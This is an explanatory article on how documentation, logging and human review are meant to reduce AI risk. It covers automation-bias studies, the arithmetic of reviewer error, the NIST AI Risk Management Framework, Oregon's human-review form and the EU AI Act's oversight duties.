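# Accountability and human-computer interaction in AI risk management

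## How documentation, logs and human review are meant to reduce AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk management is the work organisations do to find, measure and reduce the harm their AI systems might cause. Some of this work is technical, such as testing a model before release, but three of the most common controls, documentation, logs and human oversight, work only through people. Documentation is a written account of a system's data, purpose, tests and limits, for the people who will use, buy or inspect it. A log automatically records what a system does and when. Human oversight means that people monitor a system in use and have the power to question it, stop it, or override it by rejecting or changing what it recommended or was about to do.

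The US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes versions of documentation, logging and human review in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and the European Union's AI Act makes them legal duties for high-risk systems. There is much less evidence on whether adopting these controls reduces errors and harm. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise AI agents, describes "significant empirical gaps" in research on oversight. Most of that research is conceptual or tests people on artificial checking tasks, and few studies follow people as they oversee real systems.

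### Why accountability and interface design belong in risk management

In NIST's usage, the risk of an event depends on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. NIST defines risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk", a definition it takes from the international standard ISO 31000. A control is any measure meant to make the harm smaller or less likely.

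People often use "accountability" loosely to mean good conduct in general. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article on European government, defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or a superior. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Those consequences need not be certain, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

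Under this definition, openness alone does not make an organization accountable. A hospital that publishes a description of its diagnostic AI is transparent, but it becomes accountable only when a particular body can question it about the tool and act if the answers are poor. In its framework, NIST claims only that documentation "can" improve transparency, human review and accountability. That modesty is appropriate, because a document gives such a body something to ask about but does not ensure that it asks.

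Human-computer interaction is the field that designs, builds and evaluates interactive computer systems for people to use, and studies what happens around them. This definition dates from 1992 and comes from SIGCHI, the computing profession's group for the subject; University of Glasgow's *What's HCI?* repeats it. A duty to oversee an AI system reduces risk only to the extent that the overseer can see what the system is doing, understand it and act on it. If the screen shows a score with no sign of how uncertain it is, or hides the override button three menus down, the duty has little practical effect. For this reason, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concentrates on the user interface and how designers can keep the benefits of automation while leaving people able to catch critical failures and discrimination.

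Holding people accountable without giving them a workable interface can also be unfair. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no real means to do so. When something goes wrong, the overseer takes the blame for the designer's or employer's fault.

### The chain from a control to an outcome

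An outcome here means a change in errors, harm or unfair treatment, as distinct from compliance with a rule or use of a tool. Between a control and an outcome lie several steps:

1. The control exists.
2. Someone uses it.
3. That person notices the problem.
4. Someone with the authority and the time acts on it.
5. Errors or harm fall.

The chain simplifies what oversight researchers describe. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or milder, and they set out the conditions this requires. The overseer must get the right information in time, notice the relevant cues and interpret them correctly. The overseer must also have the permission, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention must be feasible without unacceptable drawbacks.

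Failures at successive steps compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a control exists and that each of the four later steps succeeds four times in five. The control then prevents harm in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of cases, or about 41%, even though each step usually works.

Gaube and colleagues use a hospital example that illustrates all three controls. An AI tool scans head CT images for bleeding in the brain and gives each a probability, and a radiologist reviews the result. The tool's provider, the body that developed it or put it on the market, might state in its documentation that it tested the tool only on adults. The hospital is the deployer, the body that uses the system in its own work. Its purchasing team may read the statement and file it without the night-shift doctor ever seeing it. A doctor who has read it must still remember it when the scan is of a child. She must also be free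 to disregard the score and have time to read the scan without it. The document may also become inaccurate, because the tool's performance can drift after the provider's tests.

Software writes logs automatically, but people must do more work before the logs reduce risk. Unless someone connects a log of scores and diagnoses to an alarm, any benefit goes to later patients, not to the one whose bleed the tool missed. Logs are useful for finding patterns, such as a rise in missed bleeds after the hospital changes its scanner. To find one, the log must hold the final diagnosis as well as the score, and someone must review many entries together. That person, probably a safety officer or an engineer, must then persuade someone to suspend the tool or have the vendor retrain it.

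A human reviewer can be assigned without actually reviewing, and this is easy to miss because a name on a rota looks like a working control. The radiologist has to open the scan, not just accept the score. Gaube and colleagues describe noticing an error as a signal detection task, in which the reviewer gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to step in, and can step in too late or without good reason. Stepping in also takes time, and an employer with targets for cases per hour rewards quick acceptance. Unlike a document or a log, a reviewer can directly make things worse by overriding a correct result.

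For each case that follows, whether a law, a car crash or an experiment, it matters how far along this chain the evidence reaches. A count of published documents shows that a control exists. Showing that the control reduces errors or harm requires comparing results with and without it.

### Automation bias

People who review a machine's output are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to assume all is well when it flags nothing, instead of checking for themselves. Its two forms are omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction or warning from the aid without checking it or despite available evidence that contradicts it.

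In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often people missed events that an automated aid failed to flag and how often they followed its wrong instructions. Eighty undergraduates tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to points on a map in a simple flight simulation, and half of them had an aid that prompted them about events. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six. The students with the aid knew that it was imperfect and that their other instruments were always right. They still missed 2.44 of the six unprompted events on average, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same events. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, and only one of them followed none.

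These students guessed that the aid was about 81% reliable when the true figure was 94%, but they relied on it anyway. Overall, the aid helped, as students who had it got 88.67 events right out of 100, against 83.68 for the others. They did better on the many events where its prompts were correct and worse on the few where it failed.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found the same pattern in a task closer to real work. They asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each case contained one real prescribing error, and the system's alerts were correct, incorrect or switched off. When the alerts were incorrect, the system missed the real error and flagged a safe drug.

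Without the alert system, students missed the real error in 49.1% of cases. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%, but when the system failed to flag the error, the figure rose to 77.8%. False alarms led students to drop the safe drug in 64.3% of cases, compared with 7.4% when no alert appeared. The researchers had told students to double-check every alert, and a standard drug reference was available from the same screens, but in these cases the chain still broke before anyone noticed the problem.

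Both experiments used students and simulations, and Lyell and colleagues made the system fail far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the percentages do not apply to a hospital ward. The direction of the effect is harder to dismiss, but its cause is less clear. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier studies and linked complacency about automation to heavy workload, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Lyell and colleagues varied the complexity of the cases and interrupted some of the students, but neither made a difference. They also cite earlier studies in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice. If that is common, a lighter workload would help some reviewers and leave others just as prone to error.

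### The ironies of automation

Psychologists anticipated this difficulty well before modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and flight decks where computers handled routine control and a human operator monitored them, taking over when something went wrong. Designers tended to see the operator as unreliable, so they automated as much as they could. The operator was left with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, often an arbitrary collection of the hardest ones.

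Manual skill fades without practice, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years watching a screen may now be a novice. But operators have to take over when the process is behaving strangely and demands more skill than usual. They also lose track of the current situation. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what it was doing, whereas someone who suddenly has to step in has very little information to act on.

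Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Laboratory studies of vigilance suggested that when little is happening, even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when they fail. One traditional remedy was to make operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write numbers down without taking them in. Logs that software compiles automatically don't require even that much attention from operators.

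Her most serious objection is that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the work better than a person, then asks a person to check that it is working well. When the computer is faster and weighs more factors than any human can, the operator cannot follow each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". The most reliable systems may also need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

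Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies of control rooms, and not all of it applies to human review of AI. A loan officer with an afternoon to review a file is in a better position than an operator with seconds to act, and she noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. But her point about people checking a system that outperforms them applies to both.

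### The arithmetic of review

How much a reviewer helps depends on the reviewer and also on the system. Take a yes/no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, where overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one and overriding a right answer always gives a wrong one. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review then removes this many errors per decision:

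*e·h − (1 − e)·f*

The first term is the number of errors the reviewer corrects, and the second is the number the reviewer introduces. The table applies the formula to 1,000 decisions, assuming the reviewer catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study.

| | System wrong 5% of the time | System wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
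| Errors before review | 50 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 20 | 4 |
| New errors from wrong overrides | 19 | about 20 |
| Errors after review | 49 | about 26 |

The reviewer behaves identically in both columns, but the review barely helps the weaker system and more than doubles the stronger system's errors. If a system were wrong 20% of the time, the same review would cut its errors from 200 to 136. The break-even error rate is *f / (h + f)*, here about 4.8%. Below that rate, this reviewer adds more errors than they remove.

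In-Mind's lay overview *Human oversight of AI* uses the example of an imaginary tool, DocBot, that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, compared with 80% for doctors. If each diagnosis is a yes/no question, a doctor might replace DocBot's answers with her own, which are equally accurate on the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Over 1,000 patients, she would correct 80 of DocBot's 100 errors but overturn 180 of its 900 correct diagnoses. That would leave 200 errors, the same number she would make without DocBot. To reduce errors while still catching those 80, she would have to overturn fewer than 80 of the 900 correct diagnoses, or about 9%.

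The formula doesn't account for some errors being more harmful than others. A hospital might accept several needless second looks to avoid one missed bleed in the brain. The formula also ignores changes in *h* and *f* as a system improves. If Bainbridge was right about vigilance, reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, which would make the figures in the right-hand column worse.

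*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A combination can fall short of that standard and still do better than the person alone. According to In-Mind, human involvement tends to lower accuracy when the AI performs better than the person, but people feel more comfortable with an AI system when a human takes part. A human review step can therefore increase trust in a system while adding errors.

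*READY or Not* treats the reviewer's success rate as something to measure, or at least to state openly as an assumption, before a system goes into use. The measurement has to include both *h* and *f*. An organisation that counts only the mistakes its reviewers catch would see the 20 and the 4 in the table and credit the reviewers with an improvement in both cases.

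## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the US Congress directed NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, to develop a framework for managing AI risk. NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, after three workshops and public comments on two drafts. Organisations of any size and in any sector can use it voluntarily.

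NIST calls AI systems "socio-technical", meaning that their risks depend on how people and organisations use them as well as on the software. Much of the framework therefore covers who is accountable for a system, who oversees it, and what those people need to know. NIST also warns that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings.

### The four functions

NIST groups AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers the whole organisation, including its policies, roles, training and attitude to risk. The other three can apply to a particular system. Under Map, an organisation works out what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm, and makes a first decision about whether to go ahead. Under Measure, it tests and monitors the system. Under Manage, it decides what to do about the risks it has found and how to respond when something goes wrong.

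The hospital with the brain-scan tool could apply all four functions. It would name an executive who is accountable for the tool (Govern), record that the provider tested it only on adults (Map), compare the tool's scores with later diagnoses (Measure), and restrict it to adult patients if it did badly on children (Manage).

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the framework's central chapter, has 19 categories and 72 subcategories under these functions. Each subcategory is a short statement of what an organisation should have done or set up. NIST calls these outcomes, but most describe internal arrangements, such as policies that "are in place", and few describe a change in errors or harm. An organisation can achieve the internal arrangements at the first step of the chain, where a control merely exists. A companion online playbook lists suggested actions for each subcategory, and NIST lets users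 borrow "as many – or as few" as they find relevant.

### Provisions on accountability and oversight

In GOVERN 2, the category on accountability, NIST wants the appropriate people to be "empowered, responsible, and trained" for managing AI risk. The subcategories call for documented roles and lines of communication (2.1), training (2.2), and executives who take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (2.3). NIST's *Govern*, the playbook chapter on this function, gives more practical advice, such as managing testing separately from development so that testers can correct a project its builders have become attached to. It also lists questions for organisations to answer in writing, including "Who is ultimately responsible for the decisions of the AI" and whether that person knows the system's intended uses and limits.

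In the framework's section on accountability, NIST defines transparency but not accountability. The playbook describes accountability as making a specific team and individual responsible for risk management, which is only part of what Bovens meant by the word. That description identifies who must answer, but not who can question them or impose consequences. An organisation could give those powers to a board committee, which NIST suggests setting up, or leave them unassigned.

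GOVERN 3.2 calls for policies that "define and differentiate" people's roles in overseeing AI systems and in "human-AI configurations", the various ways in which people and AI share a task. The playbook stresses the difference between using a system and overseeing it. A caseworker who consults a risk score, for example, needs different training and information from a supervisor who watches for a drop in the score's accuracy. NIST evidently knew the criticisms of relying on human reviewers when it recommended having them. Its reading list for this provision includes Ben Green's 2022 article on the flaws of policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, and Madeleine Clare Elish's article on "moral crumple zones", her term for people who take the blame when an automated system fails.

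MAP 3.4 concerns "operator and practitioner proficiency". In the playbook, NIST notes that doctors and other experts rarely help design the AI systems they use and don't need to become data scientists. The challenge is to use their knowledge of medicine. NIST suggests training, certification for operating a system within defined limits, and including operators in prototyping and testing. It also asks designers to identify features that could encourage "selective adherence", in which people follow a system's advice more readily when it matches their existing beliefs, but acknowledges that questions "remain about how to configure humans and automation".

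An organisation meets MAP 3.5 when it has "defined, assessed, and documented" its processes for human oversight. Assessing them is the hardest part. According to NIST's playbook entry, reprinted on myctrl.tools, evaluating the effectiveness of oversight procedures before a system goes into use is vital in high-stakes settings. NIST adds that attempts to govern oversight "will not be effective without organizational buy-in" and accountability mechanisms. A serious assessment would test reviewers on a mix of correct and incorrect outputs, and count both the errors they catch and the correct outputs they wrongly override. But MAP 3.5 doesn't specify a test, so an organisation could claim to have assessed its process after confirming only that every reviewer has a job description.

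Under MEASURE 2.8, organisations examine and document risks associated with "transparency and accountability". The wording is vague, but the actions NIST suggests in *Measure*, another playbook chapter, are specific. They include keeping audit logs that help staff trace errors, working with human-computer interaction experts on the controls users see, and testing explanations on operators, decision makers and the people the decisions affect. NIST also suggests keeping statistics on overrides and complaints, including response times, and auditing whether accountability roles such as an AI oversight committee are working.

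An organisation that counts overrides also has to record what the correct answer turned out to be, because the count alone doesn't show how many overrides were right. The illustrative reviewer from the earlier table overrides about 39 of every 1,000 decisions when the system is wrong 5% of the time, and about half of those overrides are right. When the system is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer overrides about 24, and only four are right.

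Several provisions concern reversing a system's results after deployment. Under MANAGE 2.4, someone must have the means and responsibility to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an entire system when it doesn't perform as intended. MANAGE 4.1 calls for monitoring plans that include "appeal and override", and MEASURE 3.3 calls for a way for users and affected communities to "report problems and appeal system outcomes".

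An appeal can catch errors that an override misses. The employee who reviews a loan decision sees only the file, while the applicant may know that the income figure in it is wrong. But applicants can appeal only if they hear about the decision, suspect a mistake and know where to complain. Appeals are therefore a weak safeguard for people who never learn that an AI system played a part.

### Appendix C and its open questions

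Appendix C, on human-AI interaction, is two pages long. In it, NIST sets out four issues that "merit further consideration and research".

1. **Roles.** Organisations need to define clearly what people do when they make decisions with AI or oversee it. A system might decide alone, pass the decision to an expert, or offer the expert an additional opinion. Some systems may need no human oversight at all, and NIST's example is a model that improves video compression.
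2. **Bias in people and organisations.** Designers and managers bring their own assumptions to a system, as its users do, and an opaque system can make the effects worse. Bias within an organisation can also influence who controls its decisions. A reviewer at the end of the process may be unable to correct, or even see, an assumption that someone made during design.
3. **Varying results.** In some tasks, such as those that depend on perceptual judgement, AI can amplify human bias until the combined decisions are more biased than those of the person or the AI alone. In well-organised teams, people and AI can also make up for each other's weaknesses.
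4. **Presentation.** People interpret the same output or explanation differently, depending on their preferences, traits and skills. A display that helps one radiologist might mislead another.

NIST writes that the degree to which people are "empowered and incentivized to challenge" AI output needs further study. It adds that data on how often and why people overrule deployed AI systems "may be useful to collect and analyze".

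These are unusual things to find in a management framework, whose readers generally want to know what to do. One reason is that organisations were already using AI when Congress asked for the framework, so NIST could not wait for researchers to settle how people should oversee it. NIST also acknowledged that there was no consensus on how to measure AI risk and that laboratory results may differ from the risks in real use. Another reason is that the framework's readers are best placed to collect the missing evidence. Only the hospital can easily find out how often its radiologists reject the tool's score, so a framework addressed to hospitals is a sensible place to suggest that they keep count.

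Specialists in human factors, the study of how people perform with machines, had pressed for this kind of attention. In *Comments on AI Framework*, Endsley (2022) told NIST that she appreciated how its first draft addressed AI's effects on human performance and decision making. Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, had recently chaired a National Academies panel on human-AI teaming, and NIST cites the panel's report in the playbook.

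GOVERN 3.2 and MAP 3.5 call on organisations to define how people will oversee AI, but Appendix C makes clear that researchers don't yet know which arrangements work. This weakens both provisions, because an organisation could follow them conscientiously and still end up with a well-documented arrangement in which nobody catches the errors. Collecting override data would help to reveal this problem, but NIST says only that it may be useful.

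Later work suggests that the questions are still open. In a 2025 publication of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind described a review of AI evaluations, most of which examined the model without the people around it. NIST (2026) reported on three workshops and a literature review about monitoring AI after deployment. It noted repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies, which could show how reviewers behave at work.

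### Oregon's human review form

Oregon has turned some of these provisions into a two-page form for its state agencies. The form, *Human in the loop documentation* (State of Oregon, June 16, 2026), is part of the state's policy on responsible AI use. For each use of AI, staff must state what needs human review, who may do it and who gives final approval. They add a log of reviews and a process for auditing it only if they consider these necessary.

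In the form's example of a low-risk internal use, the reviewer scans the AI's output and verifies names, dates, amounts, policy references and any conclusions, concentrating on facts that would cause harm if they were wrong. For repetitive work, such as using AI to turn scanned pages into text, checking a sample may be enough. Oregon notes that a well-designed system helps the reviewer by providing clear citations and traceable sources. Before releasing the output, the reviewer should be comfortable saying honestly, "I am responsible for this. If this is wrong, it's on me."

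This test is easy to apply, stops staff from treating a mistake as the software's fault, and gives reviewers a personal reason to check. But a reviewer can sincerely accept responsibility and still be wrong. The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment, for example, could have taken responsibility for their prescriptions in good faith while missing the errors that the alert system failed to flag. If an agency gives its reviewers too little time, the test may only determine in advance who gets blamed.

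Oregon says that existing approvals, such as signing off a document or closing a ticket, will often count as human review. This avoids a second set of records for routine work. However, a closed ticket looks the same whether the employee checked every figure or none, so these records can't show how much the employee reviewed.

The form ends with a list of the NIST provisions it supports: GOVERN 1.5, 2.1, 2.3 and 3.2, and MANAGE 2.4 and 4.1. It lists nothing from Map or Measure, so it leaves out the provisions on operator proficiency, the assessment of oversight and override statistics, which are the most likely to show whether review works. Although it lists MANAGE 2.4 and 4.1, the form has no steps for switching a system off or handling a citizen's appeal, so other parts of Oregon's policy would have to supply them. Oregon requires more detailed safeguards for higher-risk uses, but the form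 doesn't set them out.

The form is evidence that a control exists, but it contains no figures on how many agencies use it, how often reviewers change an output, or whether fewer mistakes reach the public.

### Evidence on the effects of adoption

NIST has been open about the lack of evidence for its framework. *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), a one-page chapter, leaves evaluation, including ways to measure "bottom-line improvements" in trustworthiness, to "future NIST activities". In the meantime, it encourages users to check periodically whether the framework has improved their ability to manage AI risk. The chapter lists nine expected benefits, including better processes, clearer policies, a stronger culture and more information sharing. All nine concern how an organisation works or what it knows, rather than reductions in harm.

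As of October 2026, no published evaluation appears to compare errors or harm in organisations with and without the framework. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes related NIST work, a draft method for designing tests of AI systems that was open for comment until October 6. That method might show whether a particular system performs well, but not whether organisations that adopt the risk framework have fewer failures.

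It would be hard to fairly compare organisations that adopt the framework with those that don't. Adoption is voluntary, and organisations that choose it may already be more careful than the rest. They also choose which subcategories to apply, so two adopters may apply almost entirely different ones. A state government like Oregon's could run a better test by introducing its review procedure in some offices before others and having independent staff check a sample of documents from both groups. That would test only one procedure, but the result would be much easier to interpret.

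### The revision

According to a June 2026 copy of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, version 1.0 is being revised. In late August, a notice on the playbook still said that an update would follow once the revised framework was ready. In the framework itself, NIST had promised only a formal review by 2028.

The revision began sooner because of politics. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a commercial guide to the changes, reports that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove certain language while the four functions stayed in place. The plan lists references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion for removal. Removing the diversity language could affect oversight indirectly, because GOVERN 3.2 is in a category headed by workforce diversity. NIST could move the provision without rewording it, but organisations still work from the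 2023 text until NIST publishes a new version.

NIST has been adding material to supplement the framework. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile, a version of the framework adapted for operators of critical infrastructure. In July it published draft templates for public documentation of AI systems and invited comments until September 16.

### Flexibility and adoption on paper

The gaps in Appendix C are a reason to keep the framework flexible. If researchers can't say which form of oversight works, a detailed mandatory rule could make thousands of organisations adopt a poor one. Needs also differ, since a video compression model and a diagnostic tool have little in common, and a small company can't support the committees of a large bank. NIST designed the framework to work alongside applicable laws and to change as people learn from using it. The framework also provides a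 shared vocabulary, which let Oregon link a two-page form to it by citing six provisions.

The main criticism is that an organisation can adopt the framework without changing how its reviewers work. It could publish a chart of roles, name a responsible executive and run an annual training course, while reviewers keep the same hourly targets and approve nearly everything. NIST acknowledges that effective risk management needs accountability mechanisms and suitable incentives, and that "Use of the AI RMF alone will not lead to these changes". The framework also lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. NIST says that development and deployment should stop when risks are unacceptable, but in most cases the organisation judges when they are.

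The ACLU (2022), a US civil liberties group, made a related objection to the second draft, arguing that communities affected by AI should be key decision-makers, with more than a "consultative" role. Under MEASURE 1.3 of the final text, organisations consult affected communities about assessments "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". People harmed by a system may therefore be able to comment, but the framework gives them no power to demand an explanation or impose a consequence.

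Whether the criticism is decisive depends on whether outsiders scrutinise the organisation. A hospital's regulator could ask to see its override statistics, and a government buyer could write MAP 3.5 into a contract and demand test results. In such cases, a voluntary framework gives outsiders a useful list of things to ask for. Without outside scrutiny, the organisation both sets the standard and judges its own compliance. Binding duties, such as those in the EU's AI Act, can make an outside authority responsible for asking the questions, but that authority will still need to know what effective oversight looks like.

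## The EU AI Act's duties on records and human oversight

Under the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), regulators can fine organisations that neglect the documentation, logging or human oversight of high-risk AI systems. A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety-related part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment, education, credit scoring and asylum. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), the European Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems to be high-risk.

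*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. Nobody can yet measure their effect, so the evidence consists of the legal text and arguments about how the duties will work.

### Who owes what, and to whom

Most of the duties fall on the provider. Under Article 9, it must run a risk management system, a continuing process of finding and reducing foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under Article 11, it must write technical documentation that shows regulators, and the outside assessors who examine some systems before sale, how the system complies with the Act. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form.

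Article 13 requires a different document for the deployer, the instructions for use. They explain what the system can and cannot do, how to interpret its output and which oversight measures the provider intends. They would ensure that the hospital with the brain-scan tool received a warning about children, but the hospital would still have to pass it on to the doctor on the night shift.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, lists three purposes for these logs: identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use.

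The Act has more specific logging requirements for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what data matched and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for hiring software, so a log of CVs and scores might comply without showing whether a recruiter opened an application or changed its ranking.

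| Duty | Who must carry it out | Who it serves | Minimum keeping period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Regulators, through the technical documentation | Ten years, as part of that documentation |
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18) | Provider | Regulators and some outside assessors | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | Deployer | Ten years, as part of the technical documentation |
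| Logging (Articles 12 and 19) | Provider | Provider, deployer and regulators | Six months for logs the provider controls |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | The deployer's overseers | None |
| Assigning overseers, monitoring and keeping logs (Article 26) | Deployer | Affected people, provider and regulators | Six months for logs the deployer controls |

Providers must keep a system's documentation for ten years, but the minimum for logs is six months. An investigator who arrives a year after a disputed decision could therefore find a full account of how the provider meant people to oversee the system, but no record of how people actually used it. A small employer might fill only two or three vacancies in six months, too few to reveal a pattern of unfair rankings. Organisations must keep logs for longer if the system's purpose calls for it, though data protection law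 may require them to delete personal data sooner.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires providers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Interface design is therefore part of the provider's legal duty. If a reviewer misses an override button because it is three menus down, the provider may be at fault as well as the reviewer.

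The oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, for example by displaying a warning beside an uncertain score. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of every rejection. Either way, the deployer's overseers must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies.
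2. Remain aware of the risk of automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

The first three abilities help an overseer notice a problem, and the last two help them act on it. The Act requires only that overseers are able to do these things. If an organisation's reviewers never override the system, it might be because the system is excellent or because the reviewers aren't checking its outputs.

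Awareness of automation bias is the least promising item on the list. The students in the experiments by Skitka and by Lyell and colleagues had reason to doubt their automated aids, but this did not protect them from the bias.

A person's ability to override a system's decisions depends on what the interface shows. Suppose hiring software ranks 500 applicants and displays the top 20. A recruiter who sees only this shortlist can easily reject someone on it, but can't rescue a strong applicant whom the software wrongly ranked 180th. Also showing a random sample of low-ranked applications would give the recruiter some chance of noticing such errors.

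For remote biometric identification, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose each catches 40% of wrong matches, like the illustrative reviewer in the earlier table. If their mistakes are independent, both would miss a wrong match 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), compared with 60% for one person. They would also reject more correct matches, about 4% instead of 2%. The benefit is smaller if both people tend to make the same mistake, which is likely when they look at the same blurred photograph.

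This two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a deportation. Article 26 gives some protection in police work by barring officers from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output of a system that identifies people from recorded material.

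### Following a hiring system from provider to deployer

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with software and compliance staff at a bank to apply the Act to software that ranks job applicants. The software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, scores how well each applicant fits the job and produces a shortlist. Recruiters make the final decision. The team turned Articles 9 to 15 and the annex on technical documentation into 94 requirements and 488 questions for developers, but has not yet measured whether answering the questions improves a system.

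If a software company sells such a system to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that built the software for its own recruiters would have both sets of duties.

Before selling the system, the company has to look for risks, such as lower scores for applicants from some linguistic backgrounds. Punzi and colleagues suggest testing the system on invented applicants with varied profiles. The company could also remove items from CVs, record how each change affects the score and put the results in its technical documentation. The system could log inputs and outputs and raise an alert when a fairness measure passes a set limit. The instructions would state which languages and CV formats the company had tested. To meet Article 14, the company would show recruiters why an applicant received their score and let them change the ranking.

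The company selling the software may not know enough to do all of this, and a recruiter can't properly oversee a score that the company can't explain. If another firm supplies the language model that does the scoring, that firm owes regulators a full technical account of the model but owes the company only high-level information. The company is still legally responsible for the finished product. The Act requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs, and the 2026 amendments allow fines for breaking this rule. Punzi and colleagues argue that trade secrets and the suppliers' stronger bargaining position can still leave gaps.

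The bank's duties begin when it uses the system. Under *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, it must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must ensure that any input data it controls, such as the job description, is relevant. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system. If it ranks its own employees for a post, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand. Under Article 86, an applicant may have a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

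The bank must also monitor the system, but as a financial institution it fulfils this duty by following its sector's rules on internal governance. Those rules are unlikely to cover recruitment software in much detail.

Suppose the system gives low scores to people who have taken parental leave. A recruiter who notices can move the affected applicants up the list, but this helps only those applicants. If the bank has reason to think that the system may endanger people's rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the regulator without undue delay and suspend use of the system. The provider can then correct the product for every customer. The recruiter is the most likely to see the pattern, so this process depends on the recruiter having time to report it and someone at the bank to report it to.

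### The dispute over automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division of duties doesn't match the causes of automation bias. Psychologists link the bias to interface design, but also to tiredness, training, workload, task difficulty and whether people must answer for their decisions. The software company controls the interface and instructions, but the bank decides how many vacancies each recruiter handles, how much training recruiters get and whether managers complain when recruiters disagree with the software.

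Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people overseeing an AI system to stay aware of automation bias, while Article 26, which covers deployers, doesn't mention it. If the provider of a hiring system added a paragraph about automation bias to the manual, and a bank using the system then gave each recruiter 300 applications a day to review, it would be hard to show that either had broken the law.

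It makes sense for Article 14 to concentrate on the interface and the instructions, because both are important influences on the reviewer and the provider controls them. Deployers have responsibilities too, since Article 26 requires them to give overseers the necessary training and support. Laux and Ruschemeier accept much of this argument. They think the two articles should be read together, which would plausibly oblige deployers to enable awareness of automation bias as far as they control its causes. Courts can't settle the matter until the duties apply.

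The company could also use its instructions, which the bank must follow, to set a maximum number of applications per recruiter per hour. But Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, so the bank could argue that staffing is its own decision. And the company has little commercial reason to set a limit that would make its product look slower than a competitor's.

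On balance, the criticism is stronger as a point about enforcement than about wording. The Act can be read to cover the bank's choices, but a regulator would have to argue for that reading in each case, and the company could respond that Article 26 never mentions the bias.

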